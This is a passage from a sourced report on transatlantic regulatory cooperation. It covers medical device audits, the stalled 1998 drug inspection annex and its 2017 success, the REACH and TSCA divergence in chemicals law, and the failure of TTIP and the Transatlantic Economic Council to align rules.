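The closest successor to the annex is the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run together. It began as a pilot in 2014 and became fully operational in 2017. A private auditing organisation inspects a factory once, against the rules of each of the five countries where the manufacturer sells, and those countries' regulators use the same report. The FDA accepts these reports in place of its own routine inspections, but still inspects when it suspects a problem. The five countries' regulators assess the auditing organisations, so the FDA does not have to trust a European authority's choice of certifier.

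The EU is only an observer in MDSAP. A European manufacturer can use an MDSAP audit to satisfy the FDA, but it still needs a notified body for the CE mark. Since 2020, EU guidance has let notified bodies take MDSAP reports into account in their follow-up audits.

The rules for those audits have also moved closer together. ISO 13485 is the international standard for quality systems at device manufacturers. The 2000 draft plan required American bodies to apply it or an equivalent when working to EU rules, and required European certifiers to learn the FDA's own inspection guides. In February 2024 the FDA issued a rule, effective 2 February 2026, that replaced most of its own quality requirements with the standard. Manufacturers in the EU already used a European version of it to show that they met the quality requirements there. The two sides have largely harmonised this part of device regulation,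 which the MRA never tried to do. The FDA still inspects companies that hold an ISO 13485 certificate.

The EU and the US still approve devices separately. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 replaced the directives that the annex cited, so the annex would have needed rewriting even if it had been in operation, as the annex on boats did. According to Daigle and Torsekar, the regulation extended clinical trials to some lower-risk products, required a unique identification code for devices and made manufacturers of riskier devices review the devices' performance at least once a year. Its main provisions were due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed them by a year.

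The EU is now reconsidering part of that change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The proposal would also amend the list of product laws attached to the EU's AI Act. The European consumer organisation BEUC objects to several of the changes. In *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), it argues that auditors should be able to visit factories unannounced without a specific cause, and that manufacturers should update their safety reports more often than the Commission proposes. The debate continued in June 2026, when the BioMed Alliance (2026), a group of European medical and research societies, published its own position.

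## How did drug factory inspections go from stalled to mutually recognised?

The FDA and the EU first agreed to use each other's drug factory inspections in 1998, but the agreement had almost no effect for nearly two decades. Its medicines annex gave the FDA three years to judge whether each of 15 national inspectorates was equivalent to its own, and the period ended before the FDA had listed any as equivalent. A second attempt began in 2014, when FDA staff started observing the EU's audits of its own inspectorates. The two sides rewrote the annex in 2017, and by 11 July 2019 the FDA had recognised the human medicines inspectorates of all 28 member states.

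### What the 1998 annex required

Under the annex, the Irish inspectorate would have checked an Irish factory making tablets for both markets for good manufacturing practice (GMP), and the FDA could have asked for the report instead of sending its own inspectors. The inspectorate would have had 60 days to supply it, or 90 if it had to inspect again. The annex also covered inspections made before a product goes on sale, for which reports would have been due within 45 days. It applied to human and veterinary medicines and their active ingredients, but not to blood, plasma, human tissues or veterinary vaccines. The inspectors worked for governments, so the MRA's procedures for designating private laboratories did not apply.

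As with devices, the FDA would "normally endorse" a report, but only if it came from an inspectorate on an agreed list of equivalent ones. The Code of Federal Regulations defined two systems as equivalent if they were similar enough for an inspection report to show whether a factory met the legal requirements. Procedures could differ, but besides good laws, an inspectorate needed "a demonstrated pattern of consistent performance" against about 30 criteria, including legal powers, rules on conflicts of interest, inspectors' training and enforcement. During the three-year transition, officials would exchange reports, train together and inspect factories jointly. A committee would then draw up the list, and the FDA could veto any inspectorate, as it could any device assessor.

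The FDA wanted a deal like this before trade officials took an interest. When it put the annex into American law, it recalled that it had begun discussing one with the Commission's industry department in 1988. Holston (1998), in *Testimony on the Agreement on Mutual Recognition*, told Congress that the Commission's trade department later took over the subject as part of its mandate for the wider MRA. The FDA stayed in because it needed help with inspections. It more than doubled its yearly foreign drug inspections during the decade and inspected 390 foreign firms in 1997, but still could not inspect them as often as it thought it should.

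### Congress asks for a plan

Holston, an FDA deputy commissioner, testified before a House subcommittee on 2 October 1998. Its members wanted to know what the assessments would involve and cost, but the FDA could not give them details. Holston warned that without extra money, the agency might move too slowly for the Commission and the industry. According to The Tan Sheet's *FDA Expects To Finish Several EU GMP Equivalency Determinations in 3 Years*, he expected to finish assessing two or three countries during the three-year transition. At that pace, assessing all 15 EU members would have taken at least 15 years.

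The subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, to follow the work. In February 1999, nearly three months into the transition, GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999) reported that the FDA had no comprehensive plan for the assessments. The agency's timetable had called for one by about July 1998. FDA officials said staff had been busy writing the regulation and had not wanted to appear to prejudge its outcome. GAO pointed out that the FDA had scheduled the plan for months before the final regulation, which was inconsistent with the second explanation.

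In April, the FDA produced a plan that projected it would finish assessing all 15 countries by the end of the transition, although it would stop work on any country with serious deficiencies until they were corrected. In August, a second GAO letter, also titled *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), put the cost at about $10 million and 125 staff-years through the first year of operation. It also found that the FDA had not decided how to apply the 30 or so criteria, or which features of its own system a European inspectorate had to share. Officials said that the assessment teams would work this out as they went along.

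The American consumer group Public Citizen (2000) called the criteria "strikingly vague" and suspected that the negotiators had written them to make it easy to find inspectorates equivalent. One criterion was whether an inspectorate had the authority to inspect. Public Citizen also wanted to know how many inspections the inspectorate did, how long they lasted and whether similar violations brought similar penalties, and it wanted the committee to meet in public. The FDA therefore risked criticism if it approved an inspectorate too readily, but the annex set no penalty if it approved none.

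### Why no inspectorate made the list

The transition period ended on 30 November 2001. Almost three years later, the European Commission's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs) and Key Elements* (2004) recorded "little activity" since that date and no decision to formally extend the period. The Commission had asked the FDA several times for a programme to evaluate the member states, most recently in March 2003, and the FDA still seemed to be considering it. The only part of the agreement in operation was a system for the two sides to warn each other about defective medicines.

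The same document suggests that the European inspectorates were not solely to blame. The EU's medicines annexes with Australia and New Zealand had operated for human medicines since 1999, and its arrangement with Switzerland since 2002. The annex with Canada, the closest comparison, also missed its first deadline, but the two sides completed the transition and it began operating in February 2003.

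Those partners had asked for less than the FDA, however. *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (US National Academies, 2020) notes that every other medicines MRA relies mainly on exchanging GMP certificates, which record that a factory complies. The FDA wanted the full inspection report, which can contain trade secrets about how a company makes its products. *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2017) names confidentiality as one of the main obstacles to the first annex, along with the FDA's doubts about the competence of some national authorities.

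The magazine adds that these doubts became critical after ten countries, most of them formerly communist, joined the EU in 2004. That helps explain why nobody revived the annex soon afterwards, but the transition had ended more than two years before they joined. The better explanation for the original failure is that the FDA had an expensive task, no extra money, no settled method and no deadline with consequences.

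### What changed between 2003 and 2016

In September 2003 the FDA, the Commission and the EU's medicines agency (now the European Medicines Agency, or EMA) began sharing non-public information under an FDA letter of cooperation that created no legal obligations. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, the FDA and EMA also ran joint inspections and compared inspection plans from about 2010.

The legal obstacle was that the FDA could not give a foreign government trade secrets from an inspection without the company's written consent. Congress removed it in the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) explains that the agency must first certify that the foreign government can protect such secrets, then obtain its written commitment to do so. The act also expressly allowed the FDA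 to recognise foreign governments' inspections if it found those governments capable of meeting American requirements.

In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe its Joint Audit Programme, in which auditors check whether a national inspectorate is doing its job. The auditors review the inspectorate's procedures and go along on a factory inspection, using 78 indicators based on those of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, a network of more than 50 regulatory authorities that includes the FDA. The FDA could therefore see how strictly the auditors applied a test whose basis it already knew, and then make its own decision, instead of inventing a test and running it alone in every country. Its staff observed 12 of these audits between 2014 and 2016, five of them in Eastern Europe.

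### The 2017 annex and its deadline

The US Trade Representative, Michael Froman, signed the new annex on 19 January 2017, the day before the Obama administration left office. The EU's trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, signed on 1 March. *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, replaced the old criteria with seven covering the legal authority to inspect, conflicts of interest, risk evaluation, factory oversight, resources, trained inspectors and the power to protect the public from bad medicines. The criteria on oversight and resources partly addressed Public Citizen's concern, because they required an inspectorate to use its resources as well as have them.

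Each country sent the FDA a package with the report of the observed audit, four inspection reports, a conflict-of-interest questionnaire, training files and a list of its factories. Once the FDA had a translation, it had 70 days to decide. It set up two teams, so it could assess two countries at a time.

The annex would begin operating on 1 November 2017 if the FDA had assessed at least eight countries. It would end automatically on 15 July 2019 unless the FDA had assessed every member state that had sent its papers on time. The FDA would get 90 more days for each late set of papers. The end date protected the EU from a deal that covered only the countries the FDA found easiest to trust. It also meant that if the FDA ran out of time on the last few countries, it would lose the inspection reports from all the others.

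The EU confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA was equivalent. The table lists the FDA's decisions, mostly from EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). EMA now leaves out the United Kingdom, which has left the EU, but JD Supra, a legal news site, listed it among the first eight countries.

| Date | Inspectorates recognised for human medicines | Total |
|---|---|---|
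| 1 November 2017 | Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | 8 |
| 1 March 2018 | Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Romania | 12 |
| 1 June 2018 | Ireland, Lithuania | 14 |
| 14 September 2018 | Portugal | 15 |
| 16 November 2018 | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Latvia | 19 |
| 28 November 2018 | Estonia | 20 |
| 7 February 2019 | Poland, Slovenia | 22 |
| 29 April 2019 | Bulgaria, Cyprus | 24 |
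| 10 June 2019 | Luxembourg, Netherlands | 26 |
| 26 June 2019 | Germany | 27 |
| 11 July 2019 | Slovakia | 28 |

The FDA finished four days before the annex would have ended. Slovakia's recognition also meant that European importers no longer had to retest each batch of human medicines made in the United States if the manufacturer had tested it there and certified the results.

### How many inspections it saved

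In *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, FDA official Abdoo (2019) reports that by December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reviewing information from European inspectorates, and that the EU had done 29 inspections at the FDA's request and the FDA 14 at the EU's. Deferrals averaged about 75 a year while most countries were still joining. That is substantial for an agency that inspected 390 foreign firms in 1997, though its workload had changed a good deal by 2019.

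These are the FDA's own counts, and they do not show where the inspectors went instead. A deferred inspection may still happen later. Abdoo acknowledges that the agency needs better data and cites the National Academies' finding that such agreements around the world had produced surprisingly little.

### Why the second attempt worked

The FDA's most obvious motive for mutual recognition was to free inspectors for factories in Asia. In 2017 it spoke of refocusing on "inspections in higher risk countries", as The Center for Biosimilars reported. The motive was not new. In 1998 GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* found that as long as five years could pass between FDA inspections of a drug manufacturer in China or India, compared with the two-year interval required at home. In 2006 the FDA made only 32 inspections in India and 15 in China, according to a House hearing transcript published by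 Vote Smart. GAO testified in 2007 that the FDA would need more than 13 years to visit every foreign plant once, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Congress Told of FDA's Lax Inspection of Foreign Drug Makers*. The need for inspectors explains why the FDA came back to mutual recognition, but not why the idea failed in 1998 and worked in 2017.

The 2012 law explains more, because it gave the FDA the power to hand over complete reports. The FDA could already make agreements before then. It had some 50 with foreign counterparts in 1998, and a 1997 law had required it to support MRAs with the EU. But it took years to use the new power. In early 2017 EMA was still complaining that the FDA blacked out trade secrets in the reports it sent to Europe, while most EU countries could send theirs complete. The two sides signed a new confidentiality agreement that August.

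Under the new annex, each regulator also gave up less discretion. Under the 1998 text, a report included the inspectorate's verdict on whether the factory complied, which the other side would normally endorse. Under the 2017 text, accepting a report means only "to rely on the factual findings" in it, so the FDA and the EU can read the same report and take different action. Although it is called mutual recognition, the arrangement is a form of reliance. It helped that the two sides' quality standards for making medicines were by then, in the FDA's words, "essentially harmonized".

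The 2017 annex could also succeed or fail on its own. Officials negotiated it alongside TTIP, the proposed transatlantic trade treaty, but it amended only one annex of the existing MRA, so it went ahead when the TTIP talks stalled. In the 1990s the Commission had insisted on settling medicines together with the other sectors.

The deadline probably mattered too, and the extension to veterinary medicines is some evidence of this. The committee widened the annex to cover them in May 2023, and on 30 May the FDA recognised 16 countries' inspectorates. The target for the rest was July 2024, according to *MRA*, a news item on a GMP compliance site. The FDA finished on 29 May 2026, almost two years late. The clause that would have ended the annex in 2019 applied only to human medicines, so the FDA faced no comparable consequence for missing the veterinary target. The comparison is imperfect because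 many countries have a separate veterinary agency that the FDA had not assessed before.

### What remains outside in 2026

As of June 2026, the arrangement covers human and veterinary medicines in all 27 member states. The FDA has separate agreements in force with the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Human vaccines and medicines made from plasma are not covered. The committee was supposed to consider adding them by July 2022, but EMA says the decision is still to come. The arrangement also doesn't cover medicines for clinical trials or advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, and it excludes blood, plasma, human tissues and veterinary vaccines altogether.

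The annex only partly covers inspections tied to a particular application. It lets one side ask the other to inspect a factory before approving a medicine, but the FDA said in 2023 that it would share and use reports from such inspections only after each side had thoroughly studied the other's programme. Until then, the FDA uses reports from routine European inspections to help decide whether it needs to inspect a factory itself before approval. Both sides can still inspect any factory themselves, though they expect to do so rarely.

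EU and US regulators can choose whether to rely on each other's inspections of factories in other countries. Since 1 October 2025, after a pilot, EU authorities have been able to postpone, case by case, an inspection they would normally make while reviewing an application if they can rely on an FDA inspection of the factory, for example one in India.

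## Why did chemicals regulation stay apart?

EU and US chemicals regulation stayed apart because the main EU law makes companies produce safety data before they sell a substance, while the main US law long left it to the regulator to show that a substance was risky. Drug inspectors on both sides already worked to much the same standards, but chemicals regulators shared little beyond laboratory test methods. By 2014 EU negotiators had given up on harmonisation and mutual recognition of chemicals rules, and proposed only closer cooperation between regulators.

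### Who has to show what

The EU adopted its chemicals law, REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), in December 2006. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year may not sell it without registering it and supplying data on its hazards. Companies that sell the same substance share their studies. The EU phased in registration for some 30,000 substances by 2018.

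The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and national authorities then look more closely at some of these substances. The most worrying ones, such as those that cause cancer, go on a candidate list. If the EU moves a substance from there to the authorisation list, each use needs a permit, and the company must show that the use is safe or that its benefits outweigh the risks. The EU can also restrict a substance for everyone. Authorisation started slowly. In July 2015 the candidate list had 166 substances, but there were only four published authorisation decisions (Elliott and Pelkmans, 2015, *Greater TTIP Ambition in Chemicals*).

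The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 let substances already on the market stay there untested. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new substance, but did not have to run a standard set of tests. The EPA often used computer models to predict a substance's hazards from its similarity to known ones. The EPA's review was still a real check, since about a third of new substances did not get approval, according to Elliott and Pelkmans.

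The EPA had much less control over existing substances. To restrict one, it had to show an "unreasonable" risk, weigh that risk against the substance's benefits and choose the least burdensome remedy. To order tests, it first needed evidence of a risk, which it often could not get without the tests. *The Incompatible Chemistry Between the EU and the US* (2016), a paper on the TTIP talks by the European consumer organisation BEUC, reports that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 chemicals in four decades and had banned none since 1991. A federal appeals court overturned the agency's ban on asbestos that year.

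Congress reformed the Toxic Substances Control Act in June 2016. The EPA now has to evaluate existing substances by fixed deadlines, can order tests without first showing a risk, and must rule on each new substance before production starts. It must also ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. But companies still do not have to register every substance with a set of safety data, so the EPA has to build the case against a substance already on the market.

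### Methylene chloride under both laws

Methylene chloride is a solvent in some paint strippers, and its fumes have killed people who used it in poorly ventilated rooms. In 2009 EU lawmakers restricted paint strippers containing 0.1% or more of it. Sales to the public ended in December 2011, and most professionals had to stop using these products by June 2012, though national governments may exempt those with training. Factories may still use them with safeguards.

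Lawmakers adopted this restriction under an older directive, and it later became part of REACH. Elliott and Pelkmans note that most EU restrictions predate REACH. The two sides therefore differed on paint strippers because of how easily each could restrict a substance it already knew to be dangerous, not because of REACH's registration rules.

In the United States, the EPA used its reformed powers in 2019 to ban the sale of these paint strippers to consumers. In 2024 it issued a broader rule that banned all consumer uses and most industrial and commercial ones, going well beyond the EU's restriction on paint strippers. Companies sued, and on 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had overturned the asbestos ban, struck down the rule and the risk finding behind it and sent both back to the agency. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), a summary from a law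 firm that specialises in chemicals, explains that the EPA must support its decisions under the act with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than most agency rules face. The court found that the EPA's risk assessment did not meet that test.

Mutual recognition of rules would have been hard to defend for chemicals. If the EU and the United States had adopted it in 2012, an American company could have sold European consumers a paint stripper that EU law banned.

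### The American campaign against REACH

The Commission set out its plans for REACH in 2001, and the US government tried to change them before they became law. Pasquier's doctoral thesis, *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance* (2022), traces the campaign through official records and interviews. In January 2002 American officials met at the offices of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, to plan a joint strategy. Secretary of State Colin Powell then signed a cable to American embassies in every EU member state and 35 other countries, warning that the law could cost American producers tens of billions of dollars in lost exports. Diplomats also lobbied governments that were about to join the EU, and 14 countries issued a joint statement asking for a more risk-based system.

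In April 2004, Democratic staff of a House committee published the Special Investigations Division's *The Chemical Industry, the Bush Administration, and European Efforts to Regulate Chemicals*, using documents obtained by a small environmental group. The emails showed American trade officials asking the industry for "themes" to use against REACH, according to Grist's *U.S. State Department Helping Chemical Industry Fight E.U. Regulation*. The Council defended the government's position, saying REACH would impose "a confusing and unworkable scheme", as *US REACH-bashing gets short shrift from Congress* reported.

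The cost of REACH was a real concern, though forecasts varied widely. The Council estimated that American firms would spend $8 billion on extra tests over ten years. *EU Regulation, Standardization and the Precautionary Principle* (Kogan 2003), a paper for an American trade association, cites a German industry study with scenarios ranging from 150,000 to 2.3 million lost German jobs. The Commission estimated in 2003 that registration would cost companies about €2.3 billion. Elliott and Pelkmans report that a 2012 review for the Commission pointed to about €4.5 billion. The Commission's estimate was therefore about half the likely cost, though the two figures may not count the same things and the EU changed the draft in the meantime. The American figure looks too high, since it covered American firms alone.

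The United States also raised its objections at the World Trade Organization, with support from Japan, China, Brazil and others. Chile worried about its copper exports. The EU answered in committee, invited foreign comments on its draft and changed parts of it. The United States never opened a formal dispute or offered a detailed alternative. The American Chemistry Council told its members that the campaign had won significant concessions, but Pasquier finds that Europeans widely thought it had backfired and may have made their leaders more determined. The campaign did not remove the duty to register every substance, which American companies disliked most.

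### What negotiators proposed instead

Companies had once hoped for much more. In 1996 the TABD, the business group behind the 1998 MRA, proposed that each side treat the other's risk assessments and notifications of new chemicals as equivalent, subject to conditions. By 2000 it had dropped the conditions. A separate proposal would have let companies sell a new polymer on one side once the other had allowed it. REACH made such ideas much harder to pursue.

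When the two sides began negotiating TTIP, the proposed trade treaty, the EU (2014) concluded in a position paper that "neither full harmonisation nor mutual recognition seems feasible". It had just reviewed REACH and decided not to amend it, and the reform bill then before Congress contained no general duty to register substances. The EU instead proposed cooperation in four areas that would leave both sides' laws unchanged.

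| Area | What the EU proposed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Priority lists | Consult each other when choosing substances to assess, and develop assessment methods together | Few substances were on both sides' lists |
| Classification and labelling | Apply the United Nations' common system to a broad range of chemicals by a set date, and work towards a shared list of classifications | OSHA used the system for workplaces, but the EPA had not adopted it |
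| New issues | Consult early on subjects such as nanomaterials and chemicals that disrupt hormones | The EU was further ahead with rules, and consumer groups feared delay |
| Data exchange | Look for ways to share confidential data | TSCA limits what the EPA may give foreign governments, and EU authorities seldom hold full study reports |

In November 2014 the Commission added an outline of a treaty annex that included a working group of regulators. Elliott and Pelkmans counted 22 steps at which American officials could have commented or exchanged information on European decisions. The chemical industry associations on both sides asked for little more in their joint proposal, and did not ask either side to recognise the other's decisions.

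The annex never took effect because TTIP stalled. Officials also discussed pilot projects on shared assessment and on classification, but these do not seem to have produced any lasting arrangement. The EPA and ECHA had already signed a statement of intent on technical cooperation in 2010, so they did not need the treaty to keep talking. The two sides had partly harmonised classification before TTIP by building on the same United Nations system. OSHA updated its version in 2024, but in 2023 the EU had added hazard classes that the UN system lacked, including one for chemicals that disrupt hormones.

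### Was the gap exaggerated?

Consumer and environmental groups thought even the modest plan went too far. In a July 2014 letter, 111 organisations raised their concerns with the chief trade officials on both sides. BEUC argued that a duty to consult American regulators, and to answer their comments by a deadline, would take up officials' time and delay action on dangerous chemicals. It also saw little to gain. Environmental lawyers had found only 32 of 288 chemicals on both sides' priority lists, and the Commission counted 17. BEUC wanted voluntary cooperation, and asked negotiators to leave chemicals out of TTIP if they would not change their approach. In July 2015 the European Parliament told negotiators to keep REACH and its implementation out of the talks.

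Elliott and Pelkmans replied that people on both sides were comparing the wrong things. The EPA is generally supposed to use TSCA only when other laws will not do. About half of the 59 federal environmental statutes in a standard collection apply to chemicals. OSHA sets exposure limits for several hundred chemicals in workplaces, the FDA controls additives in food and cosmetics, and a consumer safety law covers toys. Elliott and Pelkmans cite a count, based on figures from the 1990s, of at least 1,134 chemicals regulated under American laws other than TSCA. Companies also fear lawsuits. Elliott and Pelkmans found no systematic comparison of how well the two sides protect people.

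The reply shows that counting TSCA bans is a poor way to judge American protection, but it does not show that American and EU protection are equal. Elliott and Pelkmans themselves suspect that the EU has banned or restricted more substances, and a full comparison would also have to include the EU's many chemicals laws besides REACH. Even if protection were equal, companies would still face their main cost, which is preparing safety data on every substance they sell in the EU, including those nobody suspects of harm.

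BEUC had some evidence of delay. In December 2015 an EU court criticised the Commission for failing to act on chemicals that disrupt hormones, and BEUC believed that the TTIP talks had already discouraged that work. The ruling confirmed the delay but did not establish its cause. Elliott and Pelkmans attributed such fears to mistrust, since the EU could simply dismiss American suggestions. It could dismiss a single comment easily, but answering many takes time. The small overlap between the lists also weakened the case for the plan, because there was little duplicated work to eliminate.

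Elliott and Pelkmans proposed a joint body of experts to compare results substance by substance. They also wanted companies to be able to sell in both markets by following whichever side's rule both governments agreed was stricter. This would help companies that have to go through two procedures for the same substance. It would make less difference to a simple ban, because a paint stripper without methylene chloride is already legal in both markets.

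### What did work: Mutual Acceptance of Data

The EU and the US have accepted each other's laboratory studies for decades under an OECD system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. A laboratory in Ohio that tests whether a solvent irritates the skin can follow a test guideline that OECD countries have agreed on. It must also follow the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, which cover how it plans, records and reports a study, and the US government checks that it does. European regulators must then accept the study as if a European laboratory had done it, but they can still disagree with the EPA about whether the solvent needs a warning label or a ban.

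OECD governments adopted the binding decision behind the system in 1981. In 1989 they agreed on how to monitor laboratories, and in 1997 they opened the system to other countries. By 2015 seven countries outside the OECD had signed up, including India, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore. The system saves companies from repeating tests and spares many laboratory animals.

The OECD's own estimate of the annual savings from its wider chemicals programme, of which Mutual Acceptance of Data is the core, rose from about €153 million in 2010 to about €309 million in 2019. A study for the Commission estimated that regulatory and other non-tariff barriers added the equivalent of a 19.1% duty to EU chemical exports to the United States and 13.6% to American exports to the EU. It estimated that halving these costs would raise exports by €29.9 billion and €27.3 billion, respectively. Savings and added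 exports are different measures, but the estimates suggest that accepting test data removes only a small part of the cost of these barriers. Large chemical companies told Elliott and Pelkmans that the remaining costs were a nuisance rather than a true barrier, while small companies found them harder to overcome.

Mutual Acceptance of Data probably lasted because it requires so little of regulators. Unlike OSHA under the 1998 MRA, a regulator in the OECD system only has to accept measurements made by a method it has already agreed to. It draws its own conclusions from them, much as the FDA and the EU do with each other's inspection reports.

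### How REACH spread without a treaty

REACH changed the behaviour of companies outside the EU because they had to register their substances to sell them in the EU. Elliott and Pelkmans point out that many American chemical companies had already paid for REACH data on their existing products, so a similar American law would have cost them less than it first appeared. The EPA can also use some of this data, because it can require companies to hand over information they have given to EU authorities.

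Pasquier goes further, calling REACH the global standard and listing Japan, Canada, China, South Korea and Turkey among its followers. That probably overstates its influence. South Korea's law, in force since 2015, closely resembles REACH but is more targeted. China's 2010 rules are nicknamed "China REACH", but Elliott and Pelkmans find that they hardly follow REACH's principles. They also describe Canada's system, in which experts first pick the substances that need testing, as the alternative that American companies hoped would prevail over REACH.

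Pasquier also credits REACH with helping bring about the 2016 reform of TSCA. The reform moved American law towards broader reviews of existing chemicals, and the American Chemistry Council had come to support change, but Congress left out the universal registration that the industry had fought in Europe.

This contest over other countries' laws also made a compromise in TTIP less likely. People involved in the talks told Elliott and Pelkmans that both sides saw TTIP as a step towards worldwide rules, and that neither wanted to give up its model for a bilateral deal. The interviews are anonymous, but they help explain why the negotiators ruled out convergence so early, despite the potential gains in trade.

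### Both laws in 2026

In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the Commission promised to revise REACH, but it then postponed the proposal several times. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reported in August that major changes were unlikely soon. The EU has simplified related laws instead. In June 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to ease rules on cosmetics, fertilisers and chemical labelling, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026).

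The US Senate has been considering an overhaul of TSCA. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged senators not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). Company fees partly fund the EPA's reviews. Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Congress extended the agency's power to charge them only through a stopgap budget law, which the president signed on 2 September.

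The two sides are also at different stages with PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial compounds ("forever chemicals"). In 2023 authorities in five European countries proposed restricting almost the whole family under REACH. That October the EPA issued a rule requiring companies to report on the PFAS they had made or imported (Bergeson 2026, *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*). The EPA has since delayed the deadline more than once. On 5 August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to block the latest delay, and Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican to vote for the attempt (Borst 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

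## Why did TTIP and the transatlantic councils fail to align rules?

TTIP and the transatlantic councils failed to align rules mainly because political leaders and trade officials promised changes that only regulators and legislatures could make. The Transatlantic Economic Council, created in 2007, had no power over either group. TTIP would have bound both sides, but after 15 rounds negotiators had not agreed on how to treat each other's product standards. European opposition had weakened the talks by the time Donald Trump's election ended them. The trade framework of 2025 revived the effort for cars, but the two sides had announced no agreement on those standards by late 2026.

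### The Transatlantic Economic Council

President George W. Bush, the German chancellor Angela Merkel and the Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, created the Transatlantic Economic Council at an EU-US summit on 30 April 2007. Earlier dialogues had let regulators cooperate at their own pace. The council was led by Günter Verheugen, the Commission's vice-president for industry, and Allan Hubbard, who ran the White House's National Economic Council. They were to choose priorities, press agencies to meet deadlines and report to the yearly summit.

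The leaders had named several "lighthouse" projects, in areas such as financial markets, investment and trade security. The clearest early result was in financial markets. In November 2007 the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped requiring foreign companies that used international accounting standards to restate their results under American ones. Its staff had set out a plan for this in 2005, so the council at most sped it up.

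A dispute over chicken hurt the council's reputation most. American processors rinse poultry in chlorine and similar disinfectants, and the EU had kept such meat out since 1997. American officials treated the ban as a test of whether the council could produce results. The Commission proposed allowing the rinses under conditions, but it needed the approval of the member states, which overwhelmingly rejected the proposal in 2008. The United States took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in January 2009.

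The Transatlantic Economic Council first met in November 2007. After its second meeting, in May 2008, it had produced only modest results and each side was blaming the other. The American co-chair had no more power than the European one, because the White House could urge independent agencies to cooperate but could not make their decisions.

In November 2011, EU and US leaders asked the council to set up a working group on jobs and growth. In February 2013 the group recommended a comprehensive trade treaty, and negotiations on TTIP began that July. A treaty could offer more than the council because it would be binding and would put tariffs, public contracts and regulation into one bargain. It would also make regulators' decisions part of a trade deal, as the Commission had done with the 1998 MRA.

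### What the regulatory chapter would have done

TTIP would have dealt with regulation through annexes for particular sectors, such as cars, and a general chapter on how the two sides would handle future rules. The Commission published the EU's proposal for the general chapter in February 2015 and revised it in May, but the United States did not publish its own. Alemanno (2015) analyses the EU's proposal in *The Regulatory Cooperation Chapter of the TTIP*.

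The proposal began with good regulatory practices for all central EU and US legislation and rules. Each side would announce planned rules early, consult the public, including foreign companies, and estimate a rule's costs and benefits in an impact assessment before adopting it. Both sides already did much of this. The hope was that regulators who followed similar procedures would more often arrive at similar rules.

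A second part would apply only to rules with a significant effect on transatlantic trade or investment. Each side would have a contact office, called a focal point. If the Commission planned new safety rules for hybrid cars, for example, the American focal point could ask for an exchange about the plan. The EU would then have to take part, but regulators, not trade officials, would run the discussion. Either side could then propose a joint examination of ways to make the rules compatible. This might lead to a common rule, mutual recognition, simpler procedures or no agreement.

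A standing body, which the EU called the Regulatory Cooperation Body, would oversee the system. Companies and other groups could submit "concrete proposals" for cooperation, and Alemanno expected most exchanges to start with such proposals.

### What the gains depended on

Alemanno cites an estimate that eliminating regulatory divergence would be worth $150 billion a year to the EU and $117 billion to the United States. The figures come from a 2013 study for the Commission by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a London institute, but its assumptions differ from what Alemanno's summary suggests. In the study's ambitious scenario, the two sides would abolish all tariffs, cut the cost of non-tariff barriers by a quarter and halve the cost of barriers to public contracts. By 2027 this would add about €119 billion a year to the EU economy and €95 billion to the US economy, or roughly half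 a percent of GDP for each.

Abolishing tariffs alone would have brought the EU only about €24 billion. Most of the gain therefore depended on regulators, and the study assumed they would agree to cut the cost of non-tariff barriers by a quarter. A more cautious scenario, with a 10% cut, put the gains at €68 billion for the EU and €50 billion for the US. Even 10% was optimistic given how little the 1998 MRA had achieved. The study also held total employment fixed, so it could not show whether TTIP would create or destroy jobs overall, though politicians often promoted the treaty as a source of jobs.

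### The dispute over the treaty's legitimacy

Consumer and environmental groups feared that the chapter would give trade interests an early veto over new rules. Companies and the other government would hear of a plan, and could demand discussions and ask for more analysis, before elected lawmakers had voted. Besides the delays BEUC feared over chemicals, the groups expected this pressure to push protection towards the lower of the two sides' levels, especially where the EU was more cautious.

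Defenders of the chapter replied that it required the two sides to talk but not to agree. Each side would keep its own way of making laws and could end an exchange without changing anything. The two governments also said that TTIP would not lower protection on either side. Alemanno thought the fear of a race to the bottom lacked good evidence, but he warned against dismissing it because the chapter had profound implications for both democracies and would inevitably limit regulatory autonomy to some extent.

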